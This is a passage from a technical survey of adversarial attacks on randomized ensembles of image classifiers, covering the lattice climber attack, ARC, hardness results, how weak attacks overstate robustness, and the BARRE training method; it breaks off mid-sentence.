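Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed the lattice climber attack (LCA) to be maximal for binary linear members. It keeps a pool of members that the current perturbation fools and tries to enlarge it, using the reverse hinge loss from *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*. The average of this loss over the pool is zero exactly when every member of the pool errs (leaving ties aside). LCA works as follows:

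1. It starts with δ = 0 and an empty pool, and usually takes the members in order of decreasing probability.
2. It adds the next member to the pool and runs PGD from the current perturbation to minimize the pool's average reverse hinge loss.
3. If the loss reaches zero, LCA keeps the new perturbation and the new member. Otherwise, it removes the member and returns to the previous perturbation.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until each member has had one turn.

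In the example with biases of 0.7, LCA first moves along −u₁ and, with small steps, stops near −0.7u₁, because the loss is zero as soon as f₁ errs. It then adds f₂ and moves along −u₂ until f₂ errs too, close to −0.7u₁ − 0.7u₂. The length of this perturbation, 0.99, is within the budget, so LCA finds the true value of 0. ARC fails on the same example partly because every candidate it tries uses the whole budget.

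LCA always ends with a maximal pool if PGD finds a perturbation that fools the whole pool whenever one exists. Suppose the final pool S is not maximal. Then some perturbation fools every member of S and another member, f. When LCA considered f, the pool contained only members of S, so the same perturbation would have fooled that pool and f. PGD would therefore have found a perturbation that fooled them all, and f would have stayed in the pool, which contradicts the fact that f is not in S.

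The assumption about PGD is harder to justify. For linear members, PGD can bring the average reverse hinge loss as close to its minimum as the attacker likes, but LCA requires a loss of exactly zero. The published proof treats 1/M as the smallest positive value of the loss, where M is the number of members, and concludes that any number of steps T above ε²M² is enough with a step size of ε/√T. But the loss is continuous and can take much smaller positive values. In the example with biases of 0.7, this rule allows five steps. With five of the plain gradient steps that the underlying theorem assumes, LCA never fools both members at once, and it drops f₂. With 200 steps and the same step-size formula, it succeeds.

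A different argument recovers the result in most cases. Suppose the perturbations that fool the whole pool include a small ℓ2 ball of radius r. As long as some member of the pool is still right, a normalized step of length r reduces the squared distance to the ball's centre by at least r². PGD therefore succeeds within 4ε²/r² steps. This also holds when pixel values are bounded, provided PGD projects onto the full set of admissible perturbations. But the attacker doesn't know r in advance, so a run that ends above zero does not prove that the pool is impossible to fool.

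Consistency is easier to achieve. While the pool is empty, LCA starts each search at δ = 0 and attacks a single member. In the ℓ2 norm, it moves straight towards that member's boundary, so if its steps add up to at least ε, it fools any member whose boundary lies within ε of the input.

### How the order of members affects the result

A maximal set may not be the best one, and the set LCA finds depends on the order in which it takes the members. With two members in order of decreasing probability, LCA is optimal if its inner search works, because it fools both if possible and otherwise fools the more probable of the vulnerable ones. With three members, the same order can fail. Suppose their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a perturbation can fool either the first alone or the other two together. LCA fools the first and reports 0.6, but the true value is 0.4.

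Trying every order would make LCA optimal for linear members, because some order begins with the members of the best set, and LCA would then add them all. But five members can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

### Results on linear classifiers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues first tested LCA on random linear classifiers. They drew the weight vectors uniformly from the unit sphere, set the ℓ2 budget to 1 and varied the distances to the decision boundaries. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each number of members. All three attacks did worse as the number of members grew, but LCA had the highest average error in every configuration they tried.

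When nearly all boundaries were about 0.25 away, LCA was almost always optimal. Expected-loss PGD also did very well with up to six members, but ARC got much worse as members were added. Joint attacks did so well partly because random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Fooling M members at a distance of 0.25 therefore takes a perturbation of length about 0.25√M, which stays within the budget for up to about 16 members. When the boundaries were about 0.75 away, joint attacks were rarely possible and LCA's advantage shrank.

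### Results on neural networks

For networks, the researchers changed two parts of LCA. The loss uses the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. And because PGD may not reach zero even when zero is achievable, LCA keeps a new perturbation whenever it lowers L for the whole ensemble, then resets the pool to all members that err under that perturbation. The proof of maximality does not cover this version.

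Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the attacks on 21 ensembles of three, five or eight CIFAR-10 networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. The ensembles came from several training methods, most meant to give the members different weaknesses. LCA ran 50 steps for each pool, ARC up to 200 and expected-loss PGD up to 500. Only expected-loss PGD had random starts and five restarts. With eight members, LCA computed at most 1,800 gradients per image, ARC at most 6,400 and expected-loss PGD up to 4,000 in each run.

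LCA reported the lowest accuracy in 33 of the 42 comparisons. Some of the results were:

| Ensemble | Budget | Expected-loss PGD | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 3 members | 0.01 | 15.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 0.03 | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial training, 5 members | 0.03 | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| MRBoost (ResNet18), 5 members | 0.03 | 47.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |
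| ADP, 3 members | 0.03 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL, 8 members | 0.03 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

DVERGE, ADP and GAL are training methods that promote diversity among the members, and MRBoost builds an ensemble by boosting.

Nine of the ensembles used adversarial training or boosting and were much more robust than the rest. At the larger budget, accuracy on these nine was about 5 points lower under LCA than under ARC on average, and at least 3.8 points lower in every case. But on eight of the nine, accuracy was also lower under expected-loss PGD than under ARC, so ARC's consistency for linear members did not make it the better attack on these networks. Accuracy under LCA was 0.6 to 4.8 points lower than under the stronger of the other two attacks.

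LCA lost nine comparisons, five of them on ADP ensembles. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that the members of these ensembles have closely aligned gradients, which favours attacking them all at once. Two other losses, on undefended ensembles, were by only 0.1 points. LCA did worst on the GAL ensemble with eight members, where it came last at the larger budget. As the number of GAL members rose from three to eight, accuracy fell from 14.5% to 3.9% under expected-loss PGD but rose from 0.9% to 15.9% under LCA. LCA therefore overstated the eight-member ensemble's robust accuracy by at least 12 points. The researchers think the members may differ near the clean image but share weaknesses further out.

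Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also tried stronger attack settings on an ensemble of five networks that combined DVERGE with adversarial training. Random starts, five restarts and more steps lowered the estimated robustness from 44.6% to 43.6% under ARC, and from 39.9% to 36.5% under LCA. The original LCA estimate was therefore at least 3.4 points too high. Expected-loss PGD gave 41.9% with both 500 and 1,000 steps.

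The order of the ensemble members also mattered for networks. On four robust ensembles of five networks, the researchers ran all 120 orders and kept the best perturbation for each image. Ten random orders came within 0.38 points of that result. This gap measures only how much LCA loses by not trying every order. The true robust accuracy may be lower still, because the inner search can also fail.

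Training against LCA, the stronger attack, did not make ensembles more robust than training against expected-loss PGD. With small convolutional networks and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 34.1% after training against PGD and 27.2% after training against LCA. With larger ResNet20 networks, the corresponding figures were 50.0% and 49.6%, and training against ARC gave 46.5%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy measured across five attacks.

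### Why the best perturbation is hard to find

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that optimally attacking linear members is NP-hard by reduction from the NP-hard problem of finding a δ that satisfies as many as possible of M linear inequalities θᵢᵀδ + bᵢ ≥ 0. They turn each inequality into a member that errs at x + δ exactly when δ satisfies the inequality. They make the members equally likely, set the input to x = 0, and choose a budget large enough to reach every region into which the decision boundaries divide the space. The expected error is then the share of inequalities that δ satisfies, so an optimal attack would solve the original problem.

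As printed, the short argument in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* uses members with no bias terms and counts a score of zero as an error, so the perturbation τ = 0 would fool every member at once. Adding a small positive bias to each member fixes this. The clean input is then correctly classified, and an attacker with a large enough budget can scale τ up until the biases no longer matter. The repaired argument also shows that the best perturbation is hard to find even when L = 1.

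*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* had already offered a hardness proof in 2019, based on the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Each number becomes the probability of a member that depends on a single entry of the input. The attacker can make any selection of members err by choosing the sign of each entry, so finding a perturbation with an expected error of exactly B means finding numbers that add up to B. This shows that hitting a given error exactly is hard, but not that maximizing the error is hard. In this construction, the attacker can easily maximize the error by fooling every member.

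The same paper shows that if the number of linear members is fixed, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. M members with k labels can give at most kᴹ combinations of predictions, and the inputs that produce any one combination form a convex region. For each region, a quadratic program finds the point closest to the clean input. The attacker discards the regions that are out of reach and picks the one with the lowest L from the rest. With five members, two labels require 32 programs and ten labels require 100,000. In the example with biases of 0.7, there are four regions, and the closest point at which both members err is (−0.99, 0).

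If one perturbation can fool all the linear members, the attacker can find it by minimizing the reverse hinge loss over the whole ensemble, without searching the regions. When no perturbation fools them all, LCA can still use this loss, because it keeps only members that it can fool together.

The reverse hinge loss also worked well on networks, where it has no guarantee. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* tested it on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. PGD on this loss lowered average accuracy to 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for an attack on the averaged scores.

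*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen et al., 2020) proves that, for networks, it is NP-hard to decide whether one perturbation can fool every member of an ensemble. A maximal attack would settle this question, because if such a perturbation exists, the only maximal set is the whole ensemble. Like consistency, maximality therefore cannot be achieved in polynomial time for networks unless P = NP.

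For binary linear members, the three requirements differ much more in cost:

| Property | Guarantee when L = 1 | Cost for M binary linear members | Attacks that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | At least one member errs, if any is vulnerable | One distance calculation per member | ARC, LCA |
| Maximal | No perturbation fools the same members and one more | Up to M convex searches, longer when the shared region is small | LCA, with enough steps |
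| Optimal | L is as low as possible | NP-hard; up to 2ᴹ convex programs | Search of all regions; LCA for two members, with enough steps |

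## How missed perturbations raise reported robustness

Consistency, maximality and optimality are worst-case properties, but evaluators publish an average over a test set. How much an inconsistent attack raises that average depends on how often it fails and how much accuracy each failure adds.

### A single classifier

The test inputs of a deterministic classifier fall into three groups. The classifier gets some wrong even when they are clean, and these count as errors whatever the attack does. It gets others right under every admissible perturbation. The rest are vulnerable: the classifier is right on the clean input, but some admissible perturbation makes it err. If c is the accuracy on clean inputs and r is the true robust accuracy, the vulnerable share is c − r. An evaluator counts every vulnerable input that the attack misses as robust. If the attack misses a fraction m of them, then

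reported robust accuracy = r + m(c − r)

and the overestimate is m(c − r). A consistent attack has m = 0, so for a single classifier its figure is exact.

The miss rate m depends on the defence as well as the attack, which means that a weak attack can put two defences in the wrong order:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable inputs missed | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
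| A | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

Defence A is vulnerable on 50% of inputs, and the attack misses a fifth of them, which adds 10 percentage points to A's reported robustness. Defence B is vulnerable on 60%, and the attack misses half of them, which adds 30 points. B therefore looks 10 points more robust than A when it is really 10 points less robust. A larger test set would reduce the sampling error but not the overestimate.

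Even when an attack has the same miss rate on two defences, it can rank them in the wrong order if their clean accuracies differ. The reported figure is (1 − m)r + mc, where m is the miss rate, r is the true robust accuracy and c is the clean accuracy. For a given robust accuracy, misses therefore raise the figure more when clean accuracy is higher. With a miss rate of 20%, a defence with 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy gets a figure of 50%, while one with 70% clean and 43% robust accuracy gets 48.4%. Since adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, this error puts the defences that rely on it most heavily at a disadvantage.

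Computing m requires knowing r, but a better attack gives a lower bound on m. If one attack yields R₁ and another yields a lower R₂, the first missed at least (R₁ − R₂)/(c − R₂) of the vulnerable inputs. For example, Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained a single ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 75.96% on clean images, 45.66% under PGD and 42.36% under ARC, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both attacks. PGD therefore missed at least 9.8% of the vulnerable images, although it was designed for this kind of model.

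### A randomized ensemble

For a randomized ensemble, a failure can be partial. The overestimate is the average, over all test inputs, of

L(x + δ_A, y, α) − min over admissible δ of L(x + δ, y, α)

where δ_A is the perturbation that the attack returned. With one member, each term is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to m(c − r), provided the evaluator keeps the clean input wherever it is already an error. With several members, a term can take values in between. In the ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an attack that fools only f₂ where it could have fooled f₁ adds 0.8 to the total for that image.

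Consistency limits these terms only loosely. At a vulnerable input that all members classify correctly when clean, a consistent attack is guaranteed only to lower L to 1 − min αᵢ or below. The true value may be 0, so the attack can overstate accuracy at that input by as much as 0.5 for two equally likely members, 0.8 for five equally likely members, and 0.9 for the ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

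An attack that ignores f₂ but always fools f₁ when it can is inconsistent, because it may miss every image on which only f₂ is vulnerable. It still overstates the accuracy by at most 0.1. When it fools f₁, it leaves L at 0.1 or less, and when f₁ is robust, no attack can bring L below 0.9. On this ensemble, that is a much better guarantee than consistency alone provides.

### Ensembles built by boosted adversarial training

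The largest published test of these effects concerns boosted adversarial training. In this method, Pinot and colleagues paired an adversarially trained network f₁ with a second network f₂, which they trained on adversarial examples against f₁. They used a grid search to choose the probability of using each network.

In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence in 16 settings. They used five network architectures on CIFAR-10 and one each on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both norms in every case. Both members had the same architecture. The researchers chose the probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under expected-loss PGD, and they consistently arrived at about 0.9 for f₁. They then ran expected-loss PGD and ARC on the same ensemble with the same probabilities and the same number of steps, and computed L exactly. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust accuracies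 were:

| Architecture | Single model, PGD | Ensemble, expected-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The single model in each row is f₁. Adding f₂ seems to raise robustness by 9 to 15 points under expected-loss PGD, but every ensemble is less robust than the single model under ARC. The pattern was the same in all 16 settings. Measured robustness differed between the two attacks by 14 to 20 points in the ℓ∞ norm and by 4 to 15 points in the ℓ2 norm. Each difference is a lower bound on how much expected-loss PGD overstated the ensemble's robustness.

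The ensembles also rank differently under the two attacks. The ResNet-20 ensemble is the third most robust of the five under expected-loss PGD but the least robust under ARC. An engineer who trusted expected-loss PGD, the weaker attack, would have preferred the ResNet-20 ensemble to the MobileNetV1 ensemble, which is 4 points more robust under ARC.

The comparison with the single model, f₁, isn't quite fair, because Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked it with PGD and the ensemble with ARC. They also report ARC's results on f₁ alone for eight of the settings. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 in the ℓ∞ norm, ARC lowers f₁'s accuracy to 42.36%, which puts the ensemble 1.65 points behind rather than 5. On SVHN in the ℓ∞ norm, the ensemble does better than f₁, with 52.01% against 49.01%. It still does worse in the other seven settings. These results firmly support the claim that the ensembles bring no large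 gain, but give less support to the claim that they are always worse than a single model.

Poor tuning of expected-loss PGD does not explain the results. Restarts had slightly raised the ResNet-20 ensemble's robust accuracy under PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, ten restarts raised it from 69.21% to 70.14%, while ARC gave 55.44%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an attack on one randomly drawn member and, for the ℓ2 norm, several versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. ARC was stronger than all of these attacks at every probability they tested, by about 20 points when f₁ had a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

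Zhang and colleagues, who developed the MRBoost ensembles, independently broke the defence in 2022 with a different form of PGD, which averages the members' predicted probabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledged this a year later. Once a member is confidently wrong, the probability it assigns to the correct label hardly changes, so it has almost no influence on the gradient and the attack can work on the other members.

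### Members trained to have different weaknesses

Dbouk and Shanbhag found an even larger gap for an ensemble that its designers had not meant to randomize. They took three public ResNet-20 models trained with DVERGE and selected each with probability ⅓. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 43.36% under expected-loss PGD, close to that of a single adversarially trained model, but only 14.88% under ARC.

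The ensemble's accuracy of 14.88% under ARC means that, on average, only 0.45 of its three members were right. Perturbations that fool two or three members at once must therefore be common, since fooling only one at a time would leave an accuracy of about ⅔ or a little less. Each model had no robustness to perturbations made against itself, but was about 87% accurate on those made against another. The 87% figure shows only that PGD on one model rarely finds perturbations that fool several, since it does not search for them.

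The gap was much smaller when all the members were robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 models in the ℓ2 norm from different random starts, and each was about 62% robust. As the ensemble grew, robust accuracy followed the same trend under both attacks, with ARC only slightly stronger. Randomizing over all eight models improved robust accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

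### What an attack on one member could have ruled out

The 61.10% figure for the ResNet-20 ensemble was impossible, and anyone could have shown this without ARC. Ordinary PGD on f₁ alone leaves it right on 45.66% of the test images. Use the same perturbations against the ensemble, and suppose in the defender's favour that f₂ is right on every image. Expected accuracy is then

0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 100% = 51.1%

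True robust accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under these particular perturbations, so expected-loss PGD overstated it by at least 10 points.

For the ensemble to have an accuracy of 61.10% under expected-loss PGD, f₁ must have been right on at least 56.8% of the images. An attack on f₁ alone left it right on 45.66%. Including f₂ in the loss, with only a tenth of the weight, thus raised f₁'s accuracy under attack by at least 11 percentage points. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that attacking f₁ alone worked better than every earlier adaptive attack when f₁ had a probability of 0.8 or more.

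A tighter bound comes from using f₂'s weakness as well. It had 0% robust accuracy, so the attacker can fool it on every image where the attack on f₁ fails. Where the attack on f₁ succeeds, at most f₂ is right, which contributes 0.1. On the other images, only f₁ is right, which contributes 0.9. If r₁ is the accuracy of f₁ under PGD, the ceiling is

0.9r₁ + 0.1(1 − r₁) = 0.1 + 0.8r₁

Applied to the ensembles for which Dbouk and Shanbhag published the members' individual results, with probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1, it gives:

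| Dataset and norm | f₁ alone, PGD | Ceiling for the ensemble | Expected-loss PGD | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 68.35% | 64.7% | 74.66% | 60.15% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.55% | 52.8% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.43% | 59.9% | 69.21% | 55.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 45.66% | 46.5% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 34.60% | 37.7% | 41.91% | 28.92% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 22.29% | 27.8% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
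| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 47.61% | 48.1% | 49.62% | 42.09% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 24.33% | 29.5% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The robustness reported with expected-loss PGD exceeds the ceiling in all eight rows, by 1.5 to 14.6 points. Running ordinary PGD once on each of the two members would have been enough to reject all eight figures.

The results of the original paper fail a similar check. Pinot and colleagues gave the second member a probability of 0.2 and reported 55% accuracy under attack for the ensemble and 42% for a single adversarially trained model. If their first member was as robust as that single model, the ensemble's accuracy could be at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%. The discrepancy is larger for their Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The single model had 35% accuracy, so the same assumption gives a maximum of 48% for the ensemble, but they reported 53%.

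This check can't detect every overestimate. For the DVERGE ensemble, attacking any one member gives an upper bound of ⅔ on robustness, well above the 43.36% measured with expected-loss PGD. Only a better search for joint perturbations could show that 43.36% is too high.

### Why 0.9 and 0.1 cannot be the best probabilities

The probabilities were another warning sign. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 that if two members have a unique best mixture, it puts all the weight on f₁, all the weight on f₂, or half on each.

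Let α be the probability of f₁. For any two classifiers and any set of admissible perturbations, each input belongs to one of five groups, and a perfect attacker achieves a known expected error in each:

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | p₁ | the larger of α and 1 − α |
| Fool both at once | p₂ | 1 |
| Fool only f₁ | p₃ | α |
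| Fool only f₂ | p₄ | 1 − α |
| Fool neither | p₅ | 0 |

If a member already gets an input wrong, the attacker counts as able to fool it on that input. The ensemble's total error is the sum of each share multiplied by its error. As α varies, every term is a straight line except the p₁ term, which bends once, at α = ½. The total is therefore straight on each side of ½, so it can have a unique minimum only at ½ or at one of the ends.

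Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of the two members under a perfect attack, which are p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and p₁ + p₂ + p₄. To the right of ½, the total error changes at a rate of p₁ + η₁ − η₂, and to the left at a rate of −p₁ + η₁ − η₂. Equal probabilities are thus the unique optimum exactly when

p₁ > |η₁ − η₂|

and the error is then ½(η₁ + η₂ − p₁). This is Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper. If the condition fails, the defender can do no better than to use the more robust member alone. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 can at most tie with other choices, when the line happens to be flat.

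The theorem holds for both deep networks and linear classifiers, and for both finite test sets and whole populations. So when a grid search finds a clear optimum at 0.9, the measured curve can't be the true one. The attack must be missing more perturbations at some probabilities than at others.

For ensembles built by boosted adversarial training, the condition is almost impossible to meet. Since f₂ has no robust inputs, η₂ is 1, and p₁ would have to exceed the robust accuracy of f₁. For the ℓ∞ ResNet-20 ensemble, that accuracy is 45.66%, taking PGD's figure at face value. The attacker can fool f₁ on only 54.34% of the images, so to meet the condition, at least 84% of those images would have to have no perturbation that fools both members. Even if no perturbation ever fooled both, the best mixture would reach only 50% robust accuracy. In the ℓ2 norm, f₁ had a robust accuracy of 62.43%, and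 mixing in a member with no robustness could only lower it.

The same limit shows that ARC also misses perturbations. On SVHN in the ℓ∞ norm, ARC reduced f₁'s robustness to 49.01%, and f₂ had none. No mixture of the two can exceed 50%, yet the ensemble scored 52.01% under ARC. ARC therefore overstated the ensemble's robustness by at least 2 points. This was the only ensemble that seemed more robust than f₁ when ARC attacked both.

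Dbouk and Shanbhag extended these results to larger ensembles. With three members, one of ten mixtures is always optimal: a single member, an equal pair, one member at ½ with the others at ¼, or equal thirds. With M members of which only the first has any robustness, the ensemble's robust accuracy can't exceed the larger of that member's own robust accuracy and 1 − 1/M. They conclude that such an ensemble needs at least 1/η₁ members to be useful, where η₁ is the first member's error rate under attack, and that the ensembles of Pinot and colleagues violate this condition. The ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 satisfy it, since a first member with 42% robust accuracy requires only 1/0.58, or about 1.7, members. But two such members can reach at most 50%, so the reported 55% was impossible if their second member was as weak as the rebuilt ones.

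### Choosing a defence with a weak attack

The overestimate tends to grow when designers use the same attack to choose a defence and to evaluate it. Suppose they compare ten candidates, all with 90% clean accuracy and 40% true robust accuracy, and the attack's miss rates range from 5% to 30%. The reported robust accuracies range from 42.5% to 55%, and the designers pick the candidate with 55%, for which the attack has the highest miss rate. This variation in miss rates could easily hide small differences in true robustness.

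The grid search for α did this on a small scale. Under ARC, the ResNet-20 ensemble was most robust when f₁ had a probability of 1, which means using no ensemble. Expected-loss PGD measured 45.66% robustness there and 61.10% at a probability of about 0.9, a gain of 15.4 points. Moving a tenth of the probability to f₂ can really add at most 5.4 points, because it helps only on the 54.34% of images where the attack had fooled f₁, and by at most a tenth on each. The search chose 0.9 because the attack failed more often there.

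Training can have the same effect, because it corrects a network's errors only on the perturbations that an attack produces. In boosted adversarial training, f₂ learned only from perturbations made against f₁. It became very accurate on those but remained defenceless against perturbations made against f₂ itself. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the false impression of robustness to this imbalance. They also note that methods which push the members' gradients apart can exploit the weakness of expected-loss PGD. This can happen unintentionally if designers pursue diversity for its own sake and keep whatever scores well.

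Other kinds of defence have had similar problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used better attacks to reduce one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%. Repeated failures also affect defences that might be sound. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues observe that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness when making predictions, and they argue that the lack of strong attacks has held back research on these defences.

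The strongest attack is not always the best one to train with. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the second member of a ResNet-20 ensemble against ARC, the ensemble was more accurate on clean images but less robust on test images than after training against a PGD attack. On the training images, its robust accuracy was much higher. They suggest that ARC's perturbations do not generalize well from training to test data. Training with a weak attack does not distort the evaluation, as long as designers measure final robustness with a stronger one and do not use the weak one to choose among many candidates.

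### When randomization does help

The condition p₁ > |η₁ − η₂| requires two members of similar robustness and many inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023) points out that averaging is also likely to mislead the attack on these inputs. With equal probabilities, the true accuracy at such an input is ½, but the measured accuracy is 1 if the attack fails. Expected-loss PGD can therefore double the measured accuracy on the same inputs that justify using a randomized ensemble.

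Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member, so randomizing over equally robust members cannot lower robustness. Averaging the members' scores can lower it. In their counterexample, two linear classifiers each get a different one of two points right, even under attack. At each point, the wrong classifier has the larger score, so the averaged classifier gets both points wrong.

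The same paper uses these results in a new training method, BARRE (a boosting algorithm for robust randomized ensembles). The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations against the whole ensemble, including itself. Including the new member is the main difference from boosted adversarial training, and it prevents that member from losing its own robustness. Every ten epochs, the algorithm adjusts the members' probabilities. With up to three members, it compares only the few mixtures that can be optimal. With more, it attacks the current mixture, records how often each member errs, and shifts probability away from those that err most.

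Dbouk and Shanbhag evaluated the ensembles on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used the stronger, random-order version of ARC. For comparison, they also randomized over networks trained adversarially and independently of each other. The ensembles had five members, or four for ResNet-18:

| Architecture | Single model, ARC | Independent members, random-order ARC | BARRE, random-order ARC | BARRE, expected-loss PGD |
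|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 49.79% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 52.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 54.52% |

Under the stronger attack, BARRE still gains 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single model. The results of the two attacks differ by only about 2.4 points on BARRE, compared with 20 on the 2022 ResNet-20 ensemble, so the amount by which an inconsistent attack overstates robustness can vary widely between defences. Most of BARRE's gain comes from randomizing over several robust networks. BARRE's special training adds 1.6 points for ResNet-20 and less than one point for the other two architectures.

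Theorem 1 explains why the gains are modest. The two-member BARRE ResNet-20 ensemble had an accuracy of 44.38%, and its members had 41.99% and 41.18%. Setting the ensemble's error rate equal to ½(η₁ + η₂ − p₁), where η₁ and η₂ are the members' error rates, gives a p₁ of 5.6%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for MobileNetV1 and 5.8% for ResNet-18. If the measured accuracies are about right, the attacker must choose which member to fool on only about six images in every hundred. On most other images where a member is vulnerable, a single perturbation fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag also identify the transfer of perturbations between networks as the main obstacle to a large p₁.

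Networks trained for another purpose can work poorly in a randomized ensemble. MRBoost trains its networks to work together in a deterministic ensemble, and its fifth MobileNetV1 had only 33.40% robust accuracy on its own. When Dbouk and Shanbhag randomized over the five networks, the best probabilities they found were ¼ for each of the first four and 0 for the fifth. Using all five with equal probability lowered robust accuracy from 48.91% to 48.05%.

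BARRE's more practical advantage is that it needs less computation. Four ResNet-18 networks trained with MRBoost and combined deterministically reached 52.15% robust accuracy, almost the same as the randomized BARRE ensemble's 52.13%. But the deterministic ensemble needs 4.4 billion operations per image, while the randomized one needs only 1.1 billion.

An even stronger attack could still shrink BARRE's lead. ARC has no guarantee for networks, and on nine other robust ensembles the lattice climber attack lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than ARC did, which is about as much as BARRE gains over a single model. A better attack might also lower the single model's accuracy, so BARRE's lead would shrink only if its accuracy is overestimated by more than the single model's.

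## How attacks on single networks miss perturbations that exist

An attack can miss errors even without ensemble members to average over, as PGD did on the single adversarially trained ResNet-20. On one network, an attack that tries to maximize an objective can be inconsistent because the objective is highest at a perturbation that causes no error, or because the search never gets near the maximum.

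In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of all of them, although nearly all the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence. Earlier critics had mostly blamed failed attacks on losses that are hard to maximize. Tramèr and colleagues found a "deeper issue" in many evaluations. Even a perfect optimizer could have failed, because a higher loss did not mean a better attack. They call such a loss inconsistent. Dbouk and Shanbhag use the word similarly, but apply it to the whole attack rather than the loss.

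### Why maximizing cross-entropy can miss

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, but whether the network errs also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Suppose one admissible perturbation leads to the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), with the correct label first, and another leads to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The network classifies the first correctly, with a loss of −log 0.40 = 0.916, and the second incorrectly, with a loss of −log 0.45 = 0.799. An attacker who picks the perturbation with the higher cross-entropy keeps the first and concludes that the network is robust.

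With K labels, a network can be right even when the correct label's probability is barely above 1/K, so the loss at a correct prediction can be anything up to log K. At an error, some other label has a higher probability, so the correct label has less than ½ and the loss is above log 2. A prediction with a loss between log 2 and log K can therefore be right or wrong. This range starts at 0.69 and ends at 1.10 with three labels, 2.30 with the ten labels of CIFAR-10, and 6.91 with a thousand labels. A perfect maximizer of cross-entropy can miss an existing adversarial perturbation only if the highest loss it finds is in this range, because the network must be wrong above log K, and no adversarial perturbation exists if the highest loss is below log 2.

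With two labels the range is empty, so cross-entropy is safe if the attacker maximizes it perfectly.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a similar pair of outputs, in which the gap grows with the number of labels. They also give a complete example with a classifier, an input and a budget. The classifier is linear, with two input entries and the three scores

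z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The input is (0, −1), its correct label is 1, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8. Three of the attacker's options are:

| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | right |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | right |
| (0.566, 0.566) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.920 | wrong |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy anywhere within the budget. It lowers the correct score as far as possible without favouring either wrong label. Robey and colleagues locate this maximum by inspecting a plot, but it can also be proved. On the upper half of the disc's edge, at a sideways distance a from (0, 0.8), the sign of tanh(a) − a/√(0.64 − a²) determines whether the loss rises or falls as a increases. For positive a this expression is always negative, because tanh(a) is less than a and the square root is at most 0.8.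 The loss therefore falls steadily on both sides of (0, 0.8), so there is no second peak that restarting the attack could reach.

The gradient of cross-entropy explains the direction of the search:

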